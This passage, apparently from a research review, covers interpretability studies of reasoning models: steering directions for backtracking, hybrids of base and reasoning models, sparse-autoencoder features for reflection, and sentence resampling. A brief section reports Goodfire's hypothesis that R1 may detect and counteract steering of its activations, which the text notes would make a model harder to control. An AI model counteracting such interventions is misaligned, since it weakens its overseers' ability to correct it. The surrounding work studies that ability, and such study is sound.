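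The activations used to compute the directions came from before the backtracking began. Layer 10 worked best, and its most effective window ran from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, usually at the start of the previous sentence. Directions from this window steered the distilled model better than directions from the backtracking tokens themselves. The earlier activations can't be affected by a "Wait" that comes later.

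Ward and colleagues added both directions to both models:

| Source of the direction | Effect on the distill | Effect on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | more backtracking | no backtracking |
| Distill | more backtracking, to a similar degree | no backtracking |

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Some similarity is expected, since one model is derived from the other and both processed the same text. The steering result is more informative because the distilled model responds to a direction computed without its own activations.

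Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting how often the steered model wrote "wait" or "hmm". The concern, as with SAE labels, is that the direction might promote these words without causing any change of approach. The researchers tested several versions of this explanation.

Any disturbance might make the distill write "wait" more often, so Ward and colleagues compared the backtracking direction with five alternatives: the average activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of the current activation, and directions for deduction and for restating the task. The backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect than any of them, although random noise also increased the use of "wait" while the text stayed coherent. Very small changes to the text can have a similar effect. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that starting a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently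 triggers backtracking and makes responses considerably longer. Since many kinds of disturbance seem to make reasoning models backtrack, the comparison with other directions is much better evidence than the increase alone.

Another possibility is that the direction raises the score for "wait" directly. To check this, Ward and colleagues applied the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers, and averaged the scores over all tokens containing "wait" or "but". Adding the three-number direction from the earlier worked example raises the score for "Wait" by 3, whereas the direction from base Llama did not significantly raise the average. Directions from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering.

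This rules out direct promotion of the word, but the layers after layer 10 could still turn the direction into "wait" without the model changing its approach. Steering does seem to produce some instances of "wait" that are not real backtracking, because the word count is less accurate under strong steering. Of the sentences that the count picked out, GPT-4o classed about 63% as backtracking without steering and 48% at the highest steering strength in this check. Ward and colleagues found a higher figure, about 83%, when they judged the sentences themselves, and noticed that GPT-4o sometimes labelled backtracking as uncertainty.

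The direction also poorly predicts when backtracking occurs. It is present throughout the distill's traces, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Steering with it works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues infer that it is one of several signals that together lead the distill to backtrack, and present their result mainly as proof that a useful representation exists in the base model.

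Base Llama has the direction but does not backtrack when researchers strengthen it, so the result does not show that base models can already backtrack. Fine-tuning must have changed how the later layers respond to the direction. The direction's role in the base model is also unclear, because a word count would miss most other effects, such as more cautious wording. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may represent something more abstract that the base and fine-tuned models use differently.

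*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) finds signs that fine-tuning adds new representations as well as reusing some of the base model's. It uses a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on two models at once, to sort features into those found only in the base model, only in the reasoning model, or in both. Many of the features that most affect the probability of "wait" are shared, but a substantial number appear only after reasoning training, including some that make "wait" less likely. Some of these suppressing features are active when the model restarts its reasoning or finishes its answer.

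### Steering a base model with a reasoning model's help

In October 2025, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues published *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They steered the base model, rather than steering a reasoning model with a direction from its base, and measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage the base model gained.

They first replaced the hand-picked behaviours with categories learned from the traces. To find these categories, they trained very small SAEs, with 5 to 50 features instead of the tens of thousands in Qwen-Scope, on the average activation of each sentence. The 430,122 sentences came from answers to 12,102 questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. OpenAI's o4-mini then named each category from example sentences. Between 10 and 20 categories described the traces reasonably well.

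For each category, Venhoff and colleagues trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's sentence and less likely to write its own continuation. Because the vector is optimized only for this effect, it need not match anything the base model normally represents, unlike a difference in means. They also trained a general "bias vector" on randomly chosen reasoning text to capture its common features, such as writing in the first person.

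The resulting hybrid combines the two models as it writes:

1. The reasoning model processes the text so far, and the SAE identifies the most active category.
2. The software adds that category's vector to the base model's residual stream, a little over a third of the way through its layers. It uses the bias vector as well.
3. It tries several steering strengths, applied to shorter or longer stretches of recent text, and keeps the next token that the reasoning model considers most likely.

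Venhoff and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4%, and QwQ-32B, the reasoning model in the pair, 86.4%. The hybrid therefore closed 91% of the gap between the other two models (21.0 of 23.0 percentage points). The other October results varied widely.

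| Base model | Reasoning model | MATH500 accuracy: base, hybrid, reasoning | MATH500 gap recovered | MATH500 tokens steered | GSM8K gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distill, Qwen-1.5B | 66.2%, 68.4%, 78.6% | 17.7% | 10.7% | no gap |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1 distill, Llama-8B | 27.8%, 29.6%, 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distill, Qwen-14B | 59.1%, 74.6%, 85.7% | 58.2% | 8.5% | 64.7% |
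| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distill, Qwen-32B | 59.4%, 74.6%, 86.0% | 57.1% | 9.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4%, 84.4%, 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% | 57.9% |

The GSM8K results for the larger Qwen models are not very informative, because these base models already solved more than 90% of the problems. The 81.8% in the table means that 1.8 percentage points of a 2.2-point gap were recovered. The smallest distill did worse on GSM8K than its base model, so there was no gap to recover. Qwen2.5-32B has two different base scores on MATH500, 59.4% and 63.4%, so differences of a few points between rows may not be meaningful.

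For the hybrid with the best result, Venhoff and colleagues removed or scrambled one part at a time:

| Version of the hybrid (Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B) | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete hybrid | 84.4% |
| Categories chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
| Base model without steering | 63.4% |

They conclude that both the right vectors and the right timing are necessary. The results support a role for timing, since choosing categories at random reduced the gain by 6.6 points. But the bias vector alone, which isn't specific to any kind of reasoning step, provided 13.4 of the 21 points gained, or almost two-thirds. Most of the improvement in this pair therefore came from a general push toward writing like a reasoning model.

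The way the hybrid chooses tokens is also a problem for the timing explanation. Venhoff and colleagues correctly argue that about 15 vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of different problems. But the reasoning model also chooses among the candidate tokens, so it can influence what the hybrid writes as well as when it changes step. A few such choices might be enough to explain the hybrid's success. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* compared a small base model with a stronger reasoning model token by token and found that about 8% of tokens accounted for most of the performance gap. These tended to come very early, where the model was choosing an approach to the problem and was least certain what to write next. If the hybrid benefits mainly from help with these decisions, its success shows that the base model can carry out a good plan, but not that timing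 was all it lacked.

### How the result changed in 2026

For a 2026 version prepared for the machine-learning conference ICML, Venhoff and colleagues rebuilt the hybrid and tested nine pairs of models. They kept the four R1 distills and QwQ-32B and added four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning produced these four directly from Qwen2.5 base models, much as it produced R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

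Venhoff and colleagues trained the new vectors on positions in the reasoning model's trace where the base model's top prediction differed from the actual next token. A small additional network learned how strongly to steer at each position. Because results varied between training runs, they trained three sets of vectors for each pair and chose the best one using separate questions. Neither the training data nor the selection data included any MATH500 problems. They also compared the automatic grading with human grading and found close agreement.

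The revised hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, but only about 11% for the four R1 distills and little for QwQ-32B, the source of the original 91% figure. An earlier conference abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* had counted five models trained with reinforcement learning, which must have included QwQ. The revised version puts QwQ in a separate category because its training also included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.

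This is close to a failed replication by the original team. The October measurement may still be right, since the new hybrid works differently. But the same two models gave very different results, so the share of the gap recovered depends heavily on how researchers build the hybrid and doesn't directly measure how much reasoning ability a base model has. A low figure might mean that the base model lacks the ability, or only that these vectors failed to bring it out.

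The abstract's new conclusion from this contrast is that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models when to use mechanisms from the base model, while distillation changes the mechanisms themselves. That fits the averages, but the two groups of models differ in other ways. All four Open-Reasoner-Zero models are based on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, while the distills include one based on Llama and one based on a Qwen model specialised for mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues also limited the traces used for training to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek had trained the distills on samples that averaged 5,355 tokens, so this limit may have removed much more of the distills' reasoning than of the other models'.

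The prompts may have affected the results too. The reasoning models were told to reason step by step, while the base models and the hybrids received only the question in a simple format. Because the hybrids and their base models used the same prompt, a better prompt can't explain the hybrids' improvement. But a better prompt might have closed part of the gap between the base and reasoning models without any steering.

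The most frequently steered categories also have little to do with backtracking. In the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, they are mostly calculation, algebra, planning and stating answers. In the smallest of these models, 32% of the steering on GSM8K went to sentences that announce an answer. With the 14-billion-parameter distill, 82% of the steering on MATH500 went to restating the problem. Self-monitoring categories account for some steering, such as 18% of QwQ's on MATH500, but they appear mainly in pairs where the hybrid recovered little. The most successful hybrids therefore provide hardly any evidence that base models can already backtrack or detect when to do so.

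### Does reasoning training teach only timing?

In their 2026 survey, Hu and colleagues summarise the field's view much as the October study did. In this view, base models already have the abilities, and models trained with reinforcement learning learn when to activate them. The survey cites both Ward and Venhoff in support, but the two studies support different claims, and neither claim implies the other. Ward and colleagues show that a representation in the base model can trigger backtracking after fine-tuning. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid experiments show that a base model can solve more problems when a reasoning model guides it.

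Base Llama-3.1-8B has a direction that makes its distill backtrack, yet in October 2025 the hybrid built from the two models recovered only 1.8 percentage points of the 52-point gap on MATH500. Having the representation is clearly not enough for good performance. The distill also had to learn how to respond to it, along with whatever else those competition problems require.

Comparing a base model with a model fine-tuned from it is still a good design. Both have the same architecture, so researchers can move a direction from one to the other and attribute different responses to the training in between. But the comparison can't show which part of that training was responsible. For the R1 distills, training combined many new examples of mathematical reasoning, a new style of writing and much longer answers. A model trained on the same problems with short solutions would help separate these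 effects.

Other evidence suggests that distillation adds something new. Hu and colleagues describe circuit analyses by Park and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning and distillation activated many new attention heads for reasoning, while reinforcement learning with the group-comparison algorithm used for R1-Zero activated far fewer. *ReJump* (2025) represents each reasoning trace as a tree of partial solutions, with jumps between them, and finds that distilled models usually reason more like their teacher than like their base model. The distilled models' individual solution attempts succeeded less often than those of their base models, but they got more final answers right because they made more attempts and more varied ones. Their advantage therefore lies partly in how they search, which could reflect a change in timing or new mechanisms for exploring alternatives.

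*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simplified model that learns to move from one reasoning state to another. Training only on ideal solutions leaves the model inefficient at backtracking, and reinforcement learning corrects this. Training on reasoning traces from the reinforcement-learned model also corrects it, because those traces show how to get out of a bad state. Distillation can therefore teach the same backtracking policy in principle. If distilled models do differ more internally, the reason may be the content of the traces or the number of changes needed to imitate them, rather than distillation being unable to teach a model when to backtrack.

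Even for reinforcement learning, the evidence that training adds no new abilities is mixed. A survey by Hu and colleagues describes work by Yue and colleagues in which reasoning models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up when the number of attempts was large. This suggests that training had made successful solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems the models could solve. Other studies in the survey found solutions that the base model did not produce, and experiments on artificial tasks may explain why. In those experiments, reinforcement learning could extend a model's abilities when earlier fine-tuning had taught it the basic skills separately, apparently by teaching it to combine them in new ways, which is more than learning when to use each one.

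In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues suggested that their two smallest base models had recovered little on MATH500 because their steering directions were less clean. The revised results make size alone an unlikely explanation, since three of the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. The training method or the base model's family could also explain the difference. Every Open-Reasoner-Zero pair starts from Qwen2.5, whose pretraining emphasized mathematics and code, so its base models may have more reasoning ability for steering to bring out than Llama's. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to apply the same reinforcement learning to base models from other families, preferably including a fully open one whose pretraining data they can search for examples of backtracking.

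## Sparse-autoencoder features for reasoning and how they were tested

The backtracking directions came from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it might also learn reasoning features that nobody had thought to look for. But researchers still have to pick the reasoning features out of tens of thousands, often by looking for ones that activate around words such as "wait". In 2025, two groups reported features for backtracking, doubt and reflection in R1 and one of its distilled models. A 2026 study tested candidate reasoning features in six models and found none that reliably tracked reasoning.

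### Goodfire's features in R1

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter R1. According to the company, they were the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model. Goodfire trained one on general reasoning text and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematical reasoning. It also released databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly, which researchers can study without running R1.

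The reported features include one for backtracking, one for division and one that Goodfire labels "answer quickly". Strengthening the division feature could make R1 divide when asked to multiply 1,024 by 2. Strengthening "answer quickly" shortened R1's thinking when it was asked about the meaning of life. Both interventions worked only within a limited range of strengths.

Researchers usually start steering at the first token of a response. This failed with R1, and Goodfire had to start after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that such openings were so common in training that R1 processes them as part of the prompt. Goodfire also found tokens with unusually large activations near the end of the opening, whereas in other models it normally finds them at the start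 of the response. It does not report testing its explanation by making R1 begin its trace differently and checking whether steering starts to work at a different point.

In an ordinary model, strengthening a feature for dogs makes the output more and more about dogs until it becomes incoherent. When some features in R1 were steered very strongly, the model unexpectedly went back to its original answer, and its output became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire hypothesises that reasoning training makes a model better at detecting disturbances in its activations, which lets it correct for them.

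That would matter for safety, because a model that can counteract steering is harder to control. The evidence is still thin. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, chose the examples itself and gives no success rates. It also says it had not systematically studied how often either effect occurs or what causes it.

### Choosing features by ReasonScore

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) used a more systematic method on the Llama-8B distill, which Ward and colleagues had steered with a direction from its base model. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of 32. Half of its billion training tokens came from chatbot conversations and half from R1's reasoning traces, so this SAE, unlike those in Qwen-Scope, was trained on plenty of long reasoning.

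To choose features, they first looked for words that R1 uses much more often than ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They removed most words that are also common in books and selected ten by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They then gave each feature a score:

ReasonScore = N × H^0.7 − E

N is the feature's average activation near these cue words, divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. E is the same share everywhere else in the text. H measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words:

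H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀) / log 10

where each p is the share that falls around one of the words. H is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten and 0 if it is active around only one.

Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of all activation near cue words and 0.1% of all activation elsewhere. If it is equally active around all ten words, it scores 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003. If it is equally active around "wait" and "hmm" but none of the others, H is about 0.30 and the score is about 0.0007. If it is active only around "wait", the score is −0.001. The formula therefore excludes features that detect a single word, but a feature that detects the whole list can score very well.

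Galichin and colleagues kept the top 0.3% of features, about 200, and read the passages that activated each one. They judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration of alternatives or reflection on earlier steps. Many of the passages that activated these features most strongly contain the cue words, which the method makes almost inevitable. But at least some of the features seem to respond to more than the ten cue words, because other strongly activating passages contain none of them, such as one where the model writes "That doesn't make sense".

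### What happened when the features were strengthened

Galichin and colleagues steered the distill with each of the 46 features, adding the feature's direction at twice its highest recorded activation. On MATH-500, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They tested those nine further, along with one that shortened responses, and published results for seven of the ten. Without steering, the distill's majority vote over four answers scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table shows each feature's effect on these scores in percentage points, with the change in average reasoning length in brackets.

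| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61104 | +13.4 (3% shorter) | +1.8 (8% shorter) | +3.0 (5% shorter) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (13% longer) | +1.8 (5% longer) | +4.0 (5% longer) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (3% longer) | +1.0 (8% longer) | +3.0 (3% longer) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (19% longer) | +2.2 (5% longer) | +2.0 (8% longer) |
| 46691 | +3.4 (13% longer) | +1.0 (8% longer) | +4.0 (1% longer) |
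| 16778 | +3.4 (14% longer) | +0.8 (21% longer) | +1.0 (14% longer) |
| 3942 | +3.4 (10% shorter) | −0.2 (13% shorter) | −3.5 (15% shorter) |

The abstract reports a 2.2% gain in performance and reasoning traces 20.5% longer. Both figures are for MATH-500, but they come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the accuracy gain with traces about 5% longer, while feature 16778 produced the long traces and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Feature 61104 produced the largest gain, on AIME, and made traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks. The results therefore don't show that these features help by lengthening the model's reasoning.

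The gains are also uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the improvement from 53.3% to 66.7% is four more problems. The MATH-500 results are biased upwards because Galichin and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose most of the features. AIME and GPQA avoid that problem, but every feature is compared with the same unsteered run, so an unusually low score on that run would make them all look useful. They also did not include a comparison with random steering directions, which Ward and colleagues had used for backtracking.

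The steering clearly changed the style of the reasoning. When asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", the unsteered model spelled out the word and counted three. With steering, it found all three, then expressed doubt about its count and rechecked the word several times. The extra checking looks like reflection, but it did not improve the answer, which was already right.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also starts from keywords but adds a useful second step. It first keeps only the features that raise the scores of words associated with a reasoning strategy, which removes more than 99% of the dictionary. It then ranks the remaining features by how well steering with them produces the strategy. The paper reports a gain of 7 percentage points from redirecting models away from wrong paths. The ranking step at least shows that the chosen features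 can control behaviour, although they may do so by making the model write the keywords.

### Whether the features exist before reasoning training

Galichin and colleagues also looked for their features in base Llama-3.1-8B. They trained an SAE on the base model with ordinary web text, then continued training it on reasoning traces, on the distill's activations, or on both in turn. They counted a feature as present if any entry in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

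| Last model and text used to train the SAE | Top 200 features present | 46 hand-checked features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, web text | 6% | 0% |
| Distill, web text | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| Distill, reasoning traces (traces introduced first) | 78% | 60% |
| Distill, reasoning traces (distill introduced first) | 73% | 51% |

The researchers conclude that most of these features emerge only after reasoning training, but the second row casts doubt on this. The SAE in that row used activations from the distill, the model in which the researchers had found the features, yet it contained none of the 46 because its training text had too few reasoning traces for it to learn them. A feature's absence from an SAE's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

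The third row is better evidence, because the base model did process reasoning traces and only 4% of the features appeared. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may still represent the same information in a slightly different direction, which a fixed similarity threshold would miss. Their result is therefore compatible with the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found in base Llama. That direction's similarity to the distilled model's own is 0.74, only just above the threshold used here.

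It is also unclear how well the SAE describes the distilled model. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the SAE accounts for 68.5% of the variation in the activations. The version that Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) published at the AAAI conference reports 84.2%, although the steering results are identical in both. Either figure leaves a substantial part of the variation unexplained.

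Similar features appeared in SAEs for other layers and in Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning features occur in distinct families of models. The comparison shows that the features can appear after different reasoning training, but it doesn't show that they appear in other families, because both models descend from Llama 3.1.

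### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Features that only detect and promote hesitant wording could have produced most of these results. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

1. It is reliably active on text that contains reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning.
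3. It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

They tested six models: Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and the Llama-8B distill of R1. The distill is the only one trained to write long reasoning traces, and they tested it with Galichin and colleagues' own SAE. None of the six is a Qwen model.

To find candidates, Ma and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts, mostly from the web, cut to 64 tokens each. They recorded every feature's highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

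d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

For example, means of 3 and 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5 give a d of 0.8, which is conventionally considered a large effect. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. In the main experiments their average d was between about 0.7 and 1.0, so they separated the two kinds of text.

Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In the simplest version, they added three tokens at the beginning, spread them through the text or replaced other words with them. In other versions, they inserted short phrases, or tokens with the words that usually precede them. They then recalculated d, comparing the altered texts with ordinary ones, and classified each feature by its strongest effect in any version.

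| Effect of the inserted tokens | Classification |
|---|---|
| d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | token-driven |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | partially token-driven |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | weakly token-driven |
| smaller d, or not statistically significant | context-dependent |

The 22 configurations combine these models with different layers, two sets of reasoning text and, in two cases, other ways of ranking the features. In the 14 main ones, 45–90% of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. The results vary a good deal between models:

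| Model | Large effect | Any effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| R1 distill, Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

These ranges use the main ranking method. Ma and colleagues also tried two alternatives on one layer of Gemma-3-4B, and with those the share with any effect was 95–96%.

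The evidence that these features activate in response to a few words is stronger for some features than for others. At a d of 0.2, the lower limit for the weakest class, the activations with and without the inserted tokens overlap by about 92%. Large effects are more persuasive evidence, and between a quarter and almost half of the candidates in the distilled model show them. They are rare in the Gemma 2 models, so the problem may depend on the model or on how its SAE was trained.

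The choice of reasoning text also affected which features were selected. For the Gemma 3 models, Ma and colleagues compared the 100 candidates from a set of mathematics problems with the 100 from a set of general questions. In each comparison, only 11 to 32 features were on both lists. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both, so most of the candidates were probably specific to a subject or a style of writing.

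### Counterexamples written by a language model

Inserting tokens had little effect on the remaining candidate features, so these might respond to meaning. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these features per configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the top tokens and passages for each. Gemini proposed what each feature detects, then wrote ordinary texts meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to.

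An ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and then classified the feature as genuine or not. It classified none of the 248 features in the main configurations as genuine, and none of those it examined in the other configurations.

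One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active in a worked solution to a problem about Jane, who has seven stickers and gives four away. It was also active in a description of someone tidying a server room, which used words such as "first", "next", "effectively" and "thoroughly". It was inactive when Gemini rewrote the sticker solution as a short, impersonal explanation of the subtraction. The feature seems to detect a style of first-person narration, whatever the subject.

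The example also shows a weakness of the test. The original passage includes working out which operation to use, while the paraphrase only explains the solution. If the feature represents making a plan, the paraphrase removed the planning along with the original wording. Some of the "non-reasoning" texts are similarly debatable. In one, the narrator plans how to pack fragile china, wrapping the plates separately and protecting the cups first, so a planning feature should arguably be active.

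Gemini gave high-confidence verdicts on 236 of the 248 features. The share was lowest in the most relevant case, the R1 distill on mathematics problems, where it gave high-confidence verdicts on only 14 of 20 features.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top candidates. Accuracy on AIME stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the others. On GPQA, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, but some of the drops are large. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so a score of 13.6% suggests that steering disrupted the model's ability to give a usable answer. This experiment is little help in judging Galichin and colleagues' gains, which came from other features in another model.

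### Why a sparsity penalty may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about how an SAE could end up with features for cue words even if the model represents much more. They treat an activation during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

activation = a × (cue direction) + b × (variation)

The first part is the same in every reasoning text, like the presence of "wait". The second differs from text to text, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways, and it is spread at random over many directions. The SAE has a dictionary entry for the cue and one for each direction of variation, so it could reproduce the activation perfectly. But its training objective also penalises the total strength of the entries it uses:

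minimise (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of absolute strengths)

The solution is simple. The SAE reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4 and the variation is spread over 100 directions. The penalty reduces each strength by 0.2, or to zero if it is smaller than that, so the cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8. The variation is as large as the cue in total, but its typical strength in each direction is only 0.1, because 100 squared strengths of 0.01 add up to 1. The penalty sets about 95% of these strengths to zero and shrinks the rest. On average, the SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared strength and about 1.2% of the variation's.

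The theorem gives an upper limit for the second figure:

average squared strength kept ≤ b² × 2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Here n is the number of directions of variation and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. In the example, u is 2 and the limit is 5.4%. The limit falls as the variation is spread over more directions. With 400 directions, u is 4 and the limit is below 0.01%, while with only four, the SAE would keep about half of the variation.

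Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest entries, as Qwen-Scope does. If the variation is spread over many more directions than the SAE has active entries, the SAE can recover only a small share of it.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption that the cue is the only stable part of reasoning. If a model had a stable direction meaning "the last step was wrong", the same penalty would preserve it as well as it preserves a direction for "wait". The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that a model represents in many varying ways, but it provides no evidence that models represent reasoning this way. It also takes the SAE's dictionary as given, whereas real SAEs learn their dictionaries during training. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, which is fair.

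In this simplified model, a difference in means would also capture only the cue, because averaging over many passages cancels what varies between them and keeps what they share.

### What the negative result leaves open

Ma and colleagues make a good case that a feature's activity on reasoning text is not enough to call it a reasoning feature. Their stronger finding, that no candidate was genuine, depends on demanding criteria, which require a single feature to track reasoning in any wording without responding to the wording itself. They acknowledge that a model could spread the relevant information over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning behind it. They also report no test on a feature already known to represent a concept independently of wording, so it's hard to tell whether any feature could pass ten rounds of counterexamples from a capable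 language model.

Ma and colleagues also tested different candidate features from Galichin and colleagues, whose study they criticise. They used the same SAE but ranked its features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so they may not have tested many of the 46 hand-checked features. Their excerpts were only 64 tokens long, while the traces run to several thousand tokens, so a feature that activates only when a long calculation goes wrong would have had little chance of being selected.

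Cue words may also do some of the work of reasoning. Once a model has written "Wait", that word becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Galichin and colleagues tested this by preventing the distill from writing any of their ten cue words:

| Words the model could not write | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cue words | 20.0% | 86.6% | 41.9% |
| Ten random words (average of ten sets) | 48.6% | 89.4% | 48.5% |

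They also compare these results with an unrestricted model that scored 53.3% on AIME. The same figure appears in their steering results, where it came from a vote over four answers, but they describe the scores here as single attempts. The comparison between the two bans is more reliable, and it still shows a large loss on AIME. However, banning words such as "but" and "therefore" also forces the model into unfamiliar phrasing, which could explain part of the loss.

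Removing features may be less disruptive than removing words. vauban's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a set of research notes for a software project, summarises such an experiment from *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, which trained sparse networks to reproduce the difference between the feed-forward networks of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and those of its R1 distill. About 8.6% of the resulting features related to reasoning, and 2.4% to hesitation words such as "wait" and "hmm". According to the notes, removing the hesitation features halved the length of responses without reducing accuracy, except on the hardest benchmarks, such as AIME 2025.

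In both experiments the losses were greatest on the hardest problems. This suggests that much of a distilled model's hesitation is unnecessary on easier problems but useful on harder ones. If so, a feature that only detects and promotes "wait" could improve some answers. It would still not count as genuine under Ma and colleagues' criteria, because the word alone would activate it in ordinary text and a paraphrase without the word would not. Calling it a "reflection" feature would be misleading, even though it would play a real part in how the model reaches its answer.

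Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their 2026 conference version does not cite the criticism and still describes the features as causally linked to reasoning. Because their SAE is public, other researchers could apply the injection and paraphrase tests directly to the 46 features, using the distilled model's own full-length traces.

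## Which sentences of a reasoning trace determine the answer

Preventing the Llama distill from writing ten cue words lowered its accuracy on hard problems, so the text of a trace can affect the answer. But the ban applied to the whole trace, so it couldn't show which steps mattered. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for those steps one sentence at a time.

They chose sentences because tokens are too numerous and each carries too little meaning. The traces averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. That makes almost 9 million pairs of tokens but only about 10,000 pairs of sentences, few enough to examine how each sentence affects each later one. In a post about the study, Bogdan and Macar wrote that a trace usually has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. A sentence also often corresponds to one step of reasoning, whereas a paragraph may mix several.

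### Resampling a trace from a chosen sentence

Bogdan and colleagues studied the Qwen-14B distill of R1. From 1,000 MATH problems, they picked ten that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types adapted from Venhoff and colleagues' categories. About a third of the sentences were calculations, a fifth were recalled facts, 15.5% were plans, and 14% were expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking.

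An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the trace just before and just after it, make the model answer immediately, and compare the answers. Calculations score highest on this measure. But a calculation may only carry out a plan the model chose much earlier, and that plan scores low because the model still can't answer right after writing it.

Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning instead. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations (rollouts) that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They then compared the final answers:

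importance = Σ p_replaced(a) × log( p_replaced(a) / p_kept(a) )

The sum runs over all answers *a* that the model gives. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

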